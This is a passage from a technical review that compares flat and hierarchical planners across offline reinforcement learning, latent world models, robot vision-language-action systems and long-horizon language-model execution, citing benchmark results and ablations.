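A second level helps on all three tasks. One forced refinement helps clearly only in the point maze, and further refinements seriously hurt performance on all three tasks. Each refinement can add an error or place the target so close that the robot hardly moves. The planner does much better when it can stop refining, even though it then averages only about 1.6 refinements. In the mazes, the agent therefore needs a number of subgoals that varies with distance, often none near the goal, rather than more levels.

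The subgoals must also be good. When the researchers replaced them with random states from the recordings, the agent failed completely on all three tasks.

The study did not compare CFHRL with SAW, but both methods used the same OGBench datasets:

| Task | GCIVL (flat) | HIQL (two-level) | SAW (flat in action) | CFHRL (adaptive levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze | 0% | 46% | 68% | 82% |
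| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 0% | 65% | 73% | 68% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0% | 12% | 35% | 42% |
| One cube | 53% | 15% | 72% | 23% |
| Two cubes | 36% | 6% | 40% | 4% |
| Buttons, drawer and window | 42% | 38% | 63% | 62% |

In the mazes, the adaptive hierarchy does better with two robots and the flat policy with one. With cubes, both hierarchical agents do worse than even the simplest flat method in the table. SAW needs special settings for learning values to reach 72% with one cube, but the 32% it scores with the usual settings is still higher than either hierarchy's score. Ke and colleagues suggest that the cube tasks depend more on precise contact with the objects and don't divide as naturally into waypoints.

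This seems to conflict with the eight-cube results, where only two-level agents succeeded. The two studies used very different amounts of data, and the eight-cube task involves many more separate movements. A plausible explanation is that a second level helps an agent choose which cube to move but does little to help it grasp the cube, and with one or two cubes, grasping is most of the problem.

### Planners that generate a whole route

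Some agents trained on recorded data plan by generating a complete route to the goal, much as an image generator produces a picture. Diffuser, a flat method, starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a sequence of states and actions. Hierarchical Diffuser first generates a few subgoals and then the path between them.

Oh, Jang and Lee (2026), in *HorizonFlow*, list results for both in the nine OGBench mazes. On average, the flat version succeeded 52.6% of the time and the hierarchical version 49.8%. The averages conceal two opposite effects:

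| Robot and planner | Medium maze | Large maze | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, flat | 77% | 61% | 5% |
| Four-legged, hierarchical | 46% | 19% | 1% |
| Humanoid, flat | 39% | 6% | 1% |
| Humanoid, hierarchical | 67% | 18% | 7% |

For the point robot, the second level made little difference. In the medium maze, for example, both planners succeeded 95% of the time.

HorizonFlow has a high level that generates a route of subgoals and a low level that generates a short series of actions towards the first one. It averages 94.2% in the nine mazes, including 95.5% for the humanoid in the giant one. When Oh and colleagues removed the hierarchy, the average fell to 42.9%, one of the largest effects of a second level in any of these studies.

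This result depends on how both levels work, not just on having a second level. The high level normally generates 16 routes and keeps the one with the fewest subgoals. When it generated only one, the average fell to 56.2%, most of the way down to the flat version's score. When the low level was replaced with one that simply imitated recorded actions, and the high level stayed the same, the humanoid's success rate in the giant maze fell from 94.7% to 9.9%.

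HorizonFlow also decides the length of a route while generating it, adding subgoals until none seem to be missing. The researchers compared this with a version in which a separate network predicted the number of subgoals from the start and the goal. To keep the comparison simple, each version generated only one route at a time. In the giant maze, the four-legged robot succeeded 41.9% of the time with a flexible length and 15.7% with a predicted one. For the humanoid, the figures were 54.4% and 2.7%. As with CFHRL, success depends heavily on having the right number of subgoals for the distance.

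Like SHARSA, HorizonFlow performs better when it replans often. By default, it generates a series of actions, carries out only the first, and then generates a new series. When it carried out more of each series before generating another, average success fell from 94.3% to as low as 57.2%.

Preferring the shortest route is risky, since a route may be short only because it is impossible. This rarely happened in a simple two-dimensional maze, but in a task with three cubes, generating very many candidate routes lowered the success rate. Oh and colleagues tested only tasks in which actions have predictable results. When results depend partly on chance, HorizonFlow could have the same problem as QSO and keep choosing shortcuts that worked in the recordings only by luck.

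## Does hierarchy help planners that use learned world models?

A planner with a world model doesn't need recordings of good routes, because it can predict the results of its actions. Three 2026 studies added a second level to such planners and tested them on Push-T with the goal 75 steps away. Success rose from 17% to 61% in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* and from 40% to 45% in *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues), but fell from 18% to 15% in *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues).

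### Planning in a latent space

All three planners take camera images as input. A neural network called an encoder compresses each image into a latent state, which is a list of numbers (192 of them for Push-T in H-JEPA). A second network, the predictor, takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. It learns to do this from recordings, without rewards or labels.

To plan, the agent encodes the current image and an image of the goal. It then searches for the actions a₁ to a_H that minimise

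‖F(z, a₁, …, a_H) − z_goal‖

where z is the current latent state, F applies the predictor H times, and the bars measure distance.

One way to search is the cross-entropy method (CEM). For a Push-T goal 25 steps away, the flat planner in the first study draws 300 random action sequences from a bell curve and runs each one through the model. It keeps the 30 that end nearest to the goal, fits a new bell curve to them and draws again. After 30 rounds, it has tried 9,000 sequences. Another way is to use gradients, which are available because the model is a neural network. The planner can calculate how a small change to each action would change the final distance to the goal, and adjust all the actions together. With either method, the agent replans after carrying out the first part of its plan.

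Such an agent has no policy or value function to train, so it can pursue a new goal given only a picture of it. But the distance to that picture can be a poor measure of progress. To move a cup across a table, a robot arm must first reach for the cup, which may take the arm away from its position in the goal image. A planner that only reduces the distance may never reach for the cup. For distant goals, the planner also has to search over longer action sequences, and prediction errors accumulate.

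### Two time scales in one latent space

The first study's method, HWM, adds a second, high-level predictor that takes longer steps. To train it, the researchers pick a few moments from each recording. An action encoder compresses all the actions between two of these moments into a macro-action, a short list of numbers (four for the robot arm). The high-level predictor learns to predict the later latent state from the earlier one and the macro-action.

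The high-level planner searches for a sequence of macro-actions that ends near the goal. It gives the low-level planner the first state it predicts along that sequence as a subgoal, and the low-level planner searches for primitive actions that reach it. Both levels use the same latent space, so the low-level planner can use the subgoal directly.

HWM controlled a real robot arm, using world models trained on about 130 hours of robot recordings. Given a single image of the goal, the arm had to pick up an object and place it somewhere else. It succeeded in 70% of 50 trials with a cup and 60% of 50 trials with a box. A flat planner with the same low-level model never succeeded with either. When opening and closing drawers, the two-level planner succeeded 70% of the time and the flat one 30%.

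The flat planner failed because of the detour, not because its world model was poor. When a person gave it an extra image of the arm grasping the object, it succeeded 80% of the time with both objects. HWM achieved most of this improvement without the extra image. Like the G-shaped maze result in Henaff and colleagues' study, this is evidence that hierarchy helps when an agent has to move away from its goal temporarily. It is weaker evidence that hierarchy helps over long horizons, since picking up a cup is a short task.

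The Push-T tests did vary the distance to the goal:

| Steps to the goal | Flat | HWM (two-level) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 89% |
| 50 | 55% | 78% |
| 75 | 17% | 61% |

HWM's lead grows from 5 points to 23 and then 44, as expected if hierarchy scales better. Model size doesn't explain the lead, because a flat model with 98 million parameters, slightly more than HWM's 94 million, succeeded only 15% of the time at 75 steps. The two-level planner also did as well as the flat one or better with up to three times less computation per plan.

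In mazes that the models had not seen in training, the success rate of the two-level planner, HWM, fell from 100% for nearby goals to 83% for the most distant ones. The flat planner's success rate on the most distant goals was 44% in the study's main results and 63% in its comparison of model sizes, which puts HWM's lead at either 39 or 20 percentage points.

Part of the benefit comes from better predictions. To predict two seconds ahead in the robot recordings, the low-level model needs as many as 16 predictions in a row, while the high-level model needs one. The low-level model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the high-level model was more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds.

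Compressing the actions mattered at least as much. When the high level instead searched over the full list of primitive actions in each stretch, success on the most distant maze goals fell from 83% to 37%, lower than either figure for the flat planner. Longer steps are therefore of little use if the high level still has to choose every primitive action.

### A separate latent space for each level

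HWM represents the world in equal detail at both levels, although choosing a route through a building doesn't require the angle of the robot's knees. H-JEPA, from a team with the same lead authors as HWM, gives each level its own encoder. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of model that learns to predict latent states rather than pixels.

Each level of H-JEPA takes steps twice as long as the level below it. Training rewards an encoder for keeping information that its predictor can predict, so the higher levels tend to lose details that change too fast to predict. In a version of AntMaze with camera images, a separate network could recover the robot's position from the latent states at every level, but its estimates of the leg pose became less accurate at each higher level. In the Push-T and cube recordings, where everything moves at similar speeds, the higher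 levels discarded little.

Zhang and colleagues tested models with up to four levels, using gradients to plan. They averaged the results over three training runs:

| Task | Flat | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, from images | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| Four rooms with a moving distractor | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Moving a cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Push-T | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

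Three levels do best on every task except Push-T. Adding a fourth level didn't help in AntMaze, where results dropped from 73% to 63%, though the drop could be chance because results varied a lot between training runs.

Zhang and colleagues think the models with more levels fail on Push-T because they have too little data. Each training example must come from a single recording, and models with more levels need longer examples. A two-level model needs at least 31 steps, a three-level model 61 and a four-level model 121, but the Push-T recordings average only 125 steps. The three-level model could therefore use 58% as many examples as the flat model, and the four-level model 14%.

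This is probably part of the explanation, but not all of it. On the cube task, the four-level model had only 42% as many examples as the flat one but still did much better. All levels also train together, so a shortage of data can damage the lowest level as well. Planning with only the lowest level of the four-level Push-T model succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 40% for a model trained without extra levels.

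The type of training data also matters. For AntMaze, the researchers had recordings of a robot either wandering in random directions or heading for nearby goals. They trained two-level models one level at a time, so that each level could learn from different recordings. The success rate was 67% when the low level learned from wandering and the high level from goal-directed walking, but 2% when the recordings were swapped. A low-level model needs data covering many kinds of movement, while a high-level one needs recordings in which a series of movements takes the robot to a different place.

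### Shorter searches or a better measure of distance?

H-JEPA splits the search into shorter ones and also measures the distance to the goal in a more abstract space. The second change could help a flat planner too. In the lowest latent space of the AntMaze model, almost every place far from the goal seems equally distant, so the distance doesn't show whether the planner is getting closer. In the higher spaces, the distance grows steadily along the corridors.

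To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues ran a flat search with the lowest-level model and changed only the space in which it measured distance. With the three-level AntMaze model, this flat planner succeeded at most 22% of the time, compared with 73% for the full hierarchy, so a better measure of distance was not enough on its own to match the full hierarchy.

Splitting the search alone was not enough either. The researchers also used the same code and data to build a version of HWM with several time scales but only one latent space. In AntMaze, H-JEPA with three levels succeeded almost twice as often as this version, so most of the gain there evidently depends on both changes.

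Other tasks gave different results. In the four rooms, using the abstract measure in a flat search raised the three-level model's success from 43% to 71%, and the full hierarchy reached 96%. HWM did about as well as H-JEPA there, so a planner that splits the search may not need the abstract measure. On the cube task, the abstract measure gave no clear benefit to a flat search, but the full hierarchy raised success from 25% to 60%, so shorter searches must account for most of that gain.

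Shorter searches also make the distance more reliable. The researchers measured how consistently it fell along recordings of an expert, on a scale where 1 means it never rises. Across the four tasks, the distance to the final goal scored between 0.48 and 0.75, while H-JEPA's distance to nearby subgoals scored between 0.89 and 1.00. A planner that always reduces its distance to the next subgoal is therefore much less likely to get stuck.

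### When the high level exploits its own model

Caselli and colleagues asked whether a second level would help if they simply added it to an existing planner. They started with LeWM, a small flat world model that is also the lowest level of H-JEPA, and left it unchanged. Their extension, Hi-LeWM, adds a high-level predictor and an action encoder that work much as they do in HWM. On Push-T, this simple hierarchy did worse than the flat planner at every distance:

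| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Simple hierarchy | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Search near recordings, replanning | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| Search near recordings, fixed list of subgoals | 70.7% | 64.0% | 22.0% |

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the high-level planner's subgoals with true later states from the recordings. Success at 50 steps rose from 38.7% to 73.3%, above the flat planner's 52.7%. The low-level planner could follow good subgoals, so the problem had to be the high-level planner's choice of subgoals.

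They then compared the high-level model's predictions with what happened in the recordings, over two macro-actions:

| Macro-actions | Error after the first | Error after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the recording | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Chosen by the planner | 0.347 | 0.011 |

With real macro-actions, the error grows from the first prediction to the second, as expected. When the planner chooses the macro-actions, the final state matches the goal almost perfectly, but the state in between is far from the recorded one. When the researchers turned these intermediate states back into images, the images were blurred, and the low level could not reliably reach the states. This suggests that the large error in the middle doesn't just mean the planner found a different route.

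The high-level planner had exploited errors in its own model. Its search scores only the final state, so it finds macro-actions that the model predicts will end at the goal, whether or not the path there is possible. For the robot in the office building, the search could find a code that takes it from the lobby to the kitchen in two steps, the first of which ends inside a wall. The low level would then head for the wall, because it receives only that first state as its subgoal.

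A flat planner has less room for this mistake, because the robot can carry out any motor command within the allowed range. A macro-action in Hi-LeWM is a list of 32 numbers, and most such lists don't correspond to any real sequence of actions. Suppose each number in a random list independently has a 90% chance of being in the range that the model saw in training. A list of four numbers is then entirely within that range 66% of the time, but a list of 32 only 3% of the time. Shortening the list did not fix the problem by itself. In one variant of Hi-LeWM that used eight numbers instead of 32, success was 42% for 50 steps and 20% for 75.

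Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024), in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, had already found this problem in an agent that learns by trial and error. Their two-level agent did not outperform standard methods, and they named exploitation of the high-level model as a central difficulty. A flat agent usually corrects such errors because it tries the action that the model overrated, fails, and trains on the failure. In a hierarchy, the high level may choose an abstract action that the action encoder never produces from real behaviour. That abstract action then never appears in new data, so the model's prediction for it stays wrong. The three planners from 2026 learn from fixed recordings, so they don't get such corrections at any level.

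### Keeping the search near recorded behaviour

Caselli and colleagues address this by starting each candidate plan from macro-actions taken from a real recording and letting the search vary them only slightly. With this limit and regular replanning, success at 75 steps rose from 15.3% to 32.7%, well above the flat planner's rate. At 50 steps it rose to 48.7%, still slightly below the flat planner's rate.

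At 50 steps, the hierarchy overtook the flat planner only when the high level planned once, at the start, and the low level followed the resulting subgoals on a fixed schedule. This raised success to 64.0% with the limit on the search, but success was only 42.0% without it. Caselli and colleagues suggest that frequent replanning may disrupt a plan that is already good. At 75 steps, however, the fixed schedule succeeded only 22.0% of the time, probably because the later subgoals were less accurate and the agent could not revise them.

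The best way to act therefore depends on the distance, and someone using the method would have to know which to choose. The comparison also slightly favours the hierarchy, because for the two longer distances the researchers report the best of three settings for the flat planner but tried eight for the hierarchy.

On a cube task, the flat planner succeeded about as often at 75 steps (53.3%) as at 50 (52.0%), but even the simple hierarchy reached 66.7% at 75. The hierarchy did best when its high level planned only one macro-action at a time. The search then scores the subgoal itself, so a plan can't score well while relying on an impossible intermediate step.

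HWM and H-JEPA were both designed with a limit on the high-level search. They store about 4,000 recent macro-actions from training and start the search from typical values of these. They also restrict each number in a macro-action to the middle 96% of its stored values. The simple version of Hi-LeWM searched without restriction, which is probably an important reason it failed where the other two succeeded. Testing HWM without its limit would show how much the limit matters.

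Flat planners can also benefit from staying close to the training data. *FF-JEPA* (2026) starts its search for primitive actions from ones that are likely in the current state, because world models can be unreliable for transitions unlike those in training.

### Skills that do what the model predicts

If the robot can carry out all of the planner's abstract actions, there are fewer impossible plans for the search to return. Gürtler and Martius (2025), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Predictable Skills*, try to achieve this by training the low level to do what the high-level model predicts. Their agent, SPlaTES, learns by trial and error. Its high level plans a sequence of skills, each lasting a fixed number of steps, and a learned model predicts where each skill will end.

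The agent scores a skill's outcome by

log( p(outcome | start, chosen skill) / average of p(outcome | start, random skill) )

where p is the probability that the high-level model gives to the outcome. If the model gives it 0.8 for the chosen skill and 0.1 on average for random ones, the score is log 8, or about 2.1. To score well, a skill has to end where the model predicts, and in a different place from the other skills. At every step, the low level earns a reward equal to the increase in this score. If someone pushes the robot off course, it can earn reward by returning to the predicted path.

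This makes planning easier and execution more reliable. In one test, SPlaTES corrected the deviation after a four-legged robot was suddenly pushed, but an earlier method whose skills don't account for where they started did not. When Gürtler and Martius removed information about where each skill started from SPlaTES, its performance in a medium-sized maze fell by about 45%. When they trained the skills first and added the planner later, the success rate was low because the skills had not developed around the task.

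Planning with skills reduces computation in two ways. If each skill lasts ten steps, a plan over the same horizon has a tenth as many decisions, and the high level replans a tenth as often, so high-level planning takes about a hundredth of the computation. SPlaTES could therefore plan over whole episodes of up to 1,400 steps. It learned to carry a block over a barrier and to take long detours around walls. TD-MPC2, a flat agent with a world model, pressed the block against the barrier and got stuck behind walls.

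Gürtler and Martius then tested whether a flat agent could learn what the hierarchical one had learned. They trained a TD-MPC2 agent on the experience that SPlaTES had collected, and let the two agents take turns controlling the robot. The flat agent did almost perfectly on the barrier task but clearly worse than SPlaTES in the mazes. In the medium maze, it often failed to reach the exact goal. In the large one, it again ignored the detours, although its training data included successful ones.

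Nachum and colleagues' flat shadow agent, by contrast, mostly kept up with the hierarchical agent it learned from. Exploration can't explain the gap between the flat and hierarchical agents in the mazes, because the flat agent had seen the successful routes. Gürtler and Martius conclude that flat TD learning struggles to assign credit over such long periods, but they tested only one flat learner, TD-MPC2. Zhou and Kao's flat policy did well in long mazes, but unlike TD-MPC2, it had subgoals to learn from during training.

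### Why the studies disagree

The three studies from 2026 all include a Push-T test with the goal 75 steps away, which makes it possible to compare them. The table also includes an outside test of the models released with H-JEPA, by Xiang and Liu (2026), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*:

| Study and two-level method | Search method | Flat | Two-level |
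|---|---|---|---|
| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, HWM | CEM | 17% | 61% |
| Caselli and colleagues, simple hierarchy | CEM | 18% | 15% |
| Caselli and colleagues, search near recordings | CEM | 18% | 33% |
| Zhang and colleagues, H-JEPA | Gradients | 40% | 45% |
| Xiang and Liu, HWM | Gradients | 47% | 49% |

The flat planners' success rates vary almost as much as the hierarchical planners' do. Flat planners succeed 17% or 18% of the time with CEM and 40% or 47% with gradients, even though the gradient planners had fewer steps to finish. Caselli and colleagues' flat planner succeeded 18.0% of the time when it planned 25 steps ahead, but only 3.3% when it planned the full 75. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of flat model, planned up to 75 steps ahead with gradients and reached 40%. The studies also differ in their training and test tasks, so the search method may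 not account for the whole gap. But a second level can add less when the flat search already works fairly well.

The quality of the models matters too. Even with its search limited, Hi-LeWM reaches 33%, compared with 61% for HWM, which has about three times as many parameters and uses an image encoder trained on a much broader range of images. Caselli and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of a general limitation of hierarchy.

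Xiang and Liu's main experiment shows how much the choice of subgoals still holds these planners back, even with limits on the search. They kept HWM's trained models and low-level planner but replaced the high-level search with a small network. It learned from recordings which step to take next towards a given goal:

| Task | Flat | HWM with search | HWM with learned choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, from images | 18.0% | 35.3% | 71.1% |
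| Four rooms | 40.0% | 72.0% | 100% |
| Moving a cube | 26.0% | 51.3% | 70.4% |
| Push-T | 46.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% |

In AntMaze, better subgoals doubled the success rate without a third level or a separate latent space. The result is close to the 73% that Zhang and colleagues reached with three levels. Good subgoals also have to lie on a path the agent can follow. When Xiang and Liu placed them on a straight line between the current latent state and the goal, the success rate never exceeded 4.7%.

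The small network also made high-level planning more than 100 times faster, but the whole system ran only 1.3 to 4.4 times faster because the low-level search still took most of the remaining time.

In another version, the network predicted the next subgoal directly, without using the high-level world model. In tests with one of the three sets of trained models, this version did about as well on three tasks. It did worse in AntMaze, with 59% against 71%, but still far better than HWM's own search. The second level therefore helps in these tasks even when it doesn't plan. A policy that has learned which intermediate states come next can choose the subgoals, much as the high level of HIQL does, provided that the recordings contain suitable routes.

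On Push-T, learned subgoals made no difference. The low-level planner may be the obstacle, since pushing a block requires precise contact, which a good subgoal doesn't provide. Even with true intermediate states and a goal only 50 steps away, Caselli and colleagues' low-level planner failed in more than a quarter of its attempts.

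## Do robots need a separate planning level when they act?

Many household and factory robots of 2025 and 2026 use subgoals written in words, whereas the planners with world models choose subgoals that are lists of numbers. In these robots, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, names the next subtask, such as "pick up the plate". A vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a VLM trained further on recordings of robots, then turns those words into movement.

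*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) treats this design as a form of options. The VLM picks an option by naming it, the VLA carries it out, and a termination rule determines when the VLM chooses again. In *PAIR* (2026), a study of robots in smart homes, the VLM chooses every five seconds. It can name a new subtask, continue the current one, wait, end the task or operate a household device through software.

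Hu and colleagues give two reasons for adding the VLM. VLAs learn mostly from short recordings, so they often fail on long commands, and training on robot movements can damage the original model's reasoning ability.

The main reason to keep the VLA is speed. *Mind2Act World* (2026) let GPT-6 Astra, a large general-purpose model, control a simulated robot directly. The model succeeded in 90% of episodes of a task that requires pressing a button when it lights up, but only because the simulation paused while the model computed. Its average response took 9.2 seconds, and the hardest level of the task allows only 2.6. The model also failed every episode of the five tasks that require continuous contact or carrying a load. One of these was folding cloth, which the best VLA managed in 192 of 300 episodes.

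None of this shows that a VLA needs to be told its subtasks. To find out, researchers have to run the robot with and without the high-level planner.

### Clearing a table with and without a planner

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, made this comparison for its system *Hi Robot* (2025). The robot had to clear a table while following instructions that could include several stages, restrictions and corrections along the way. The scores were:

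| Who names the subtasks | Instructions followed | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (flat VLA) | 36% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, a general-purpose model | 35% | 63% |
| Hi Robot's own VLM | 74% | 77% |
| An expert human | 100% | 82% |

Adding GPT-4o as the high level made almost no difference, so the benefit came from a high level trained for the job. The gain was mostly in instruction-following, which doubled, whereas progress rose by 16 points. Even an expert's subtasks raised progress by only 21 points. The comparison doesn't vary the length of the task, so it provides little evidence about long horizons.

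### Switching off the high level in π0.5

The company's next system, π0.5, uses a single model for both levels. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write its policy as

π(action, subtask | observation, task) = π(action | observation, subtask) · π(subtask | observation, task)

The model first predicts a subtask in words and then a one-second chunk of 50 motor commands. The commands depend on the subtask but not directly on the task. For example, if the task is "put the dishes in the sink" and the model predicts the subtask "pick up the plate", it uses only the second phrase to choose its movements.

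To train the high level, the developers labelled the subtasks in their robot recordings by hand. They also had experts guide a trained robot through household tasks by telling it what to do one subtask at a time.

The main test used four tasks in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. The robot had to put four dishes in a sink, put an item in a drawer, put a piece of clothing in a laundry basket, and make a bed. It earned points for partial progress. For example, it got one point for picking up each dish and another for placing it in the sink, for a maximum of eight. Each version of the system had 10 trials per task, or 40 in total, and its score was the percentage of possible points it earned.

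All versions used the same procedure for producing movements:

| Version | Who names the subtasks during the task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | The model itself | Best |
| High level switched off | Nobody | Second best |
| Human high level | An expert | Below the first two |
| Trained without the experts' spoken steering | The model itself | Significantly worse than the full system |
| Trained without images and text from the web | The model itself | Significantly worse than the full system |
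| Trained without any subtask labels | Nobody | Significantly worse than the full system |
| GPT-4 as the high level | GPT-4 | Worst |

The second version learned from the subtask labels but received only the overall command when acting. It still beat every version except the full system. Black and colleagues conclude that "a significant portion of that benefit" comes from including subtasks in training. So most of the benefit a designer might credit to planning during the task may come from better learning. Zhou and Kao's SAW, which learns from subgoals and then acts with a flat policy, produced a similar result in simulated mazes.

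With 40 trials per version, small differences near the top of the ranking could be due to chance. Still, it is surprising that the human expert did not set the upper limit. The model may have learned which commands its own low level carries out well. The experts' steering data support this explanation, since leaving them out clearly hurt performance even though they made up only about 11% of the high-level examples for mobile robots. Using GPT-4 as the high level, with no training on robot data, worked worse than having no high level at all, even though the researchers gave it a list of the most common subtask labels.

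Leaving out the subtask labels substantially lowered scores on the drawer and dish tasks, which Black and colleagues take as evidence that predicting subtasks is critical there. But that version lacked both the subtask training and the predictions, so its low scores can't show that the robot needs a planner while it acts. Comparing the first two versions can test this, and the gap between them was smaller.

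This is also some of the best evidence that a single end-to-end policy can handle tasks lasting several minutes. In real homes, the same kinds of task took about two to five minutes. The full system can clean a kitchen or bedroom for 10 to 15 minutes, or 30,000 to 45,000 primitive actions at 50 commands per second. Black and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison at that length or vary the length of any one task, so the high level may matter more in longer jobs.

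### One object, then two or three

Hu and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied the length of the tasks. The short tasks involved moving one object on a table, such as putting a banana in a bowl. Four of the five long tasks involved two objects, and the fifth involved three. The tasks in a third group required interpreting an instruction, such as "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl." Each group had five simulated tasks, with 200 trials per task and a two-minute limit per trial.

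The study compared a flat VLA with two hierarchies that used the same VLA. The simple hierarchy gets a new command from a VLM at fixed intervals. The improved one lets the VLM reason before answering, gives it a written description of the scene and lessons from earlier attempts at the same task, and checks whether each subtask is complete.

| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Tasks that need interpreting |
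|---|---|---|---|
| Flat VLA | 70% | 25% | 51% |
| Simple hierarchy | 70% | 41% | 66% |
| Improved hierarchy | 78% | 67% | 81% |

As tasks get longer, the simple hierarchy's lead over the flat VLA grows from 0 to 15 points, and the improved hierarchy's lead grows from 9 to 42. We would expect this pattern if hierarchy scaled better, but the tasks involved only one to three objects.

A rough calculation suggests where the benefit comes from. If moving each object were an independent short task, a system that succeeds on 70% of short tasks would complete 49% of two-object tasks and 34% of three-object tasks, or about 46% of this set of long tasks. The flat VLA completed only 25%, which is lower than accumulated errors alone would explain, probably because it handles compound commands badly. The simple hierarchy gives it short, familiar commands and completed 41%, close to the predicted rate.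 For the improved hierarchy, the same calculation predicts 59%, but it reached 67%. Its ability to notice and repeat a failed step may be helping, as in the earlier example of retries. The calculation can't settle this, because the long tasks also use some different objects.

In simulation, the improved hierarchy had an unfair advantage because its scene descriptions and completion checks used exact information about which objects were touching. The researchers also asked a real robot, which had to rely on camera images, to place fruits on plates of matching colours. In five trials with 15 fruits in total, the flat VLA placed 3 correctly, the simple hierarchy 9 and the improved one 12. The test was small, but the three systems ranked in the same order as in simulation.

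In another simulation, Hu and colleagues used π0.5 itself as the low level. Over 150 trials on each of three tasks, the flat version succeeded 43% of the time, the simple hierarchy 70% and the improved hierarchy 84%. This seems at first to conflict with the π0.5 ablation, where switching off the high level reduced performance much less.

The instructions are probably the reason. π0.5's training data included the four household tasks, though not the same rooms, so the model could learn the usual order of steps. Hu and colleagues' tasks each require two objects in a given order, and the instructions describe the objects indirectly, for example as "the condiment you would put on a hot dog". A high level can translate this into "ketchup", a word the VLA recognizes. During action, a high level seems to be most useful when the command is unfamiliar, and less useful when the training data includes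 demonstrations of the whole task.

### An orchestrator with more to work with

Google DeepMind's report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system in two parts. The orchestrator, a VLM called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, divides the task into subtasks, judges when each one is complete and can search the web. A VLA carries out the subtasks, and it can also "think" by writing down its next steps before it moves, so it does some high-level planning itself. With this thinking turned on, the VLA made clearly more progress on multi-step tasks.

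On eight harder tasks, the developers compared the thinking VLA alone with the full system. The VLA's progress score never exceeded 44%, while the full system often scored close to 80%.

Factors other than hierarchy may explain much of this gap. Three of the tasks require a web search, for instance to find the rules for sorting rubbish, and two require the robot to remember an earlier arrangement of objects. The orchestrator is also a larger model with better general reasoning. A single policy with the same tools, memory and size might narrow the gap, but the developers didn't test one. They also didn't vary task length.

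The choice of orchestrator mattered a great deal too. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, in that role, the developers recorded these failures:

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a subtask too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA unable to complete the subtask | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

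Even with the better orchestrator, the high level caused more failures than the low level did (13% against 9%).

### Moving on too early and asking for the impossible

Hu and colleagues studied these high-level failures by making their completion check wrong at random. Performance did not suffer at an error rate of 10%. At higher rates, false reports of success did severe damage, probably because the VLM moved on to the next subtask before the robot had finished the current one. Missed successes did less harm, since a later check usually caught them. A real detector's errors may do more harm than random ones, because the detector could make the same mistake at every check if, for example, a cup hides the object from the camera.

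A fixed timer avoids false reports of success, but on long tasks, asking for a new command every eight seconds gave a 52% success rate, compared with 57% for the completion check. Letting the VLM predict how long each subtask would take gave only 44%. On short tasks, the three methods scored within four points of each other, as expected with so few subtasks to switch between.

The high level can also name a subtask that the low level can't perform. Hu and colleagues note that a perfect VLA would make hierarchy almost pointless, because it could complete any task from the original instruction. They think a more realistic future VLA would be nearly perfect only at short commands. As a stand-in, they wrote a controller that almost always carries out commands it recognises and does nothing otherwise. With this controller, the full hierarchy succeeded about 95% of the time on a set of difficult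 long tasks. Removing parts of the high level, such as its memory or the scene descriptions, could reduce this to almost zero, so better movement alone would not make up for poor commands.

The low level must follow instructions however the VLM words them. When the researchers trained a small VLA further on demonstrations from the test simulation, its success rate within the hierarchy fell from 63% to 55% on short tasks and from 41% to 8% on long ones. They think it had become worse at following rephrased instructions.

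On some long tasks, though, carrying out subtasks is a bigger problem than naming them. *HAF-VLA* (2026) tested several policies on a real humanoid in tasks that combined walking with handling objects, such as loading laundry. Over six tasks with ten attempts each, π0.5 averaged 53% of the available points, and the best system, which generates movements differently, averaged 68%. On the tasks with the most walking, π0.5 was more prone to locomotion errors, which a correct instruction to "walk to the washing machine" would not prevent.

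Black and colleagues saw another kind of high-level failure in π0.5, which sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting items away. They suggest that more memory would help, especially when a robot moves between rooms or has to remember where things are. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes. Hu and colleagues found no benefit from a longer history in their tabletop tasks. Success on long tasks was 60% when the VLM received only the last step and 59% when it received the whole episode. But everything on the table was in view, so the robot needed little memory.

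## How far can language models carry out long tasks, and does decomposition extend it?

A robot can fail to carry out a subtask even when its high-level planner has named every subtask correctly, and so can a language model working with text. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured these execution failures separately from planning failures by giving models the entire plan in advance.

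The task is to keep a running total. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, it receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to the total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both words is 57. The sequence of words is the plan and the dictionary contains all the necessary knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the plan.

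The researchers first tested two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first word. But within 15 turns, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models could look up numbers or add them almost without error when they had only one of these to do, but they made mistakes when they had to do both and keep the total up to date. Larger models lasted longer, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

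### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

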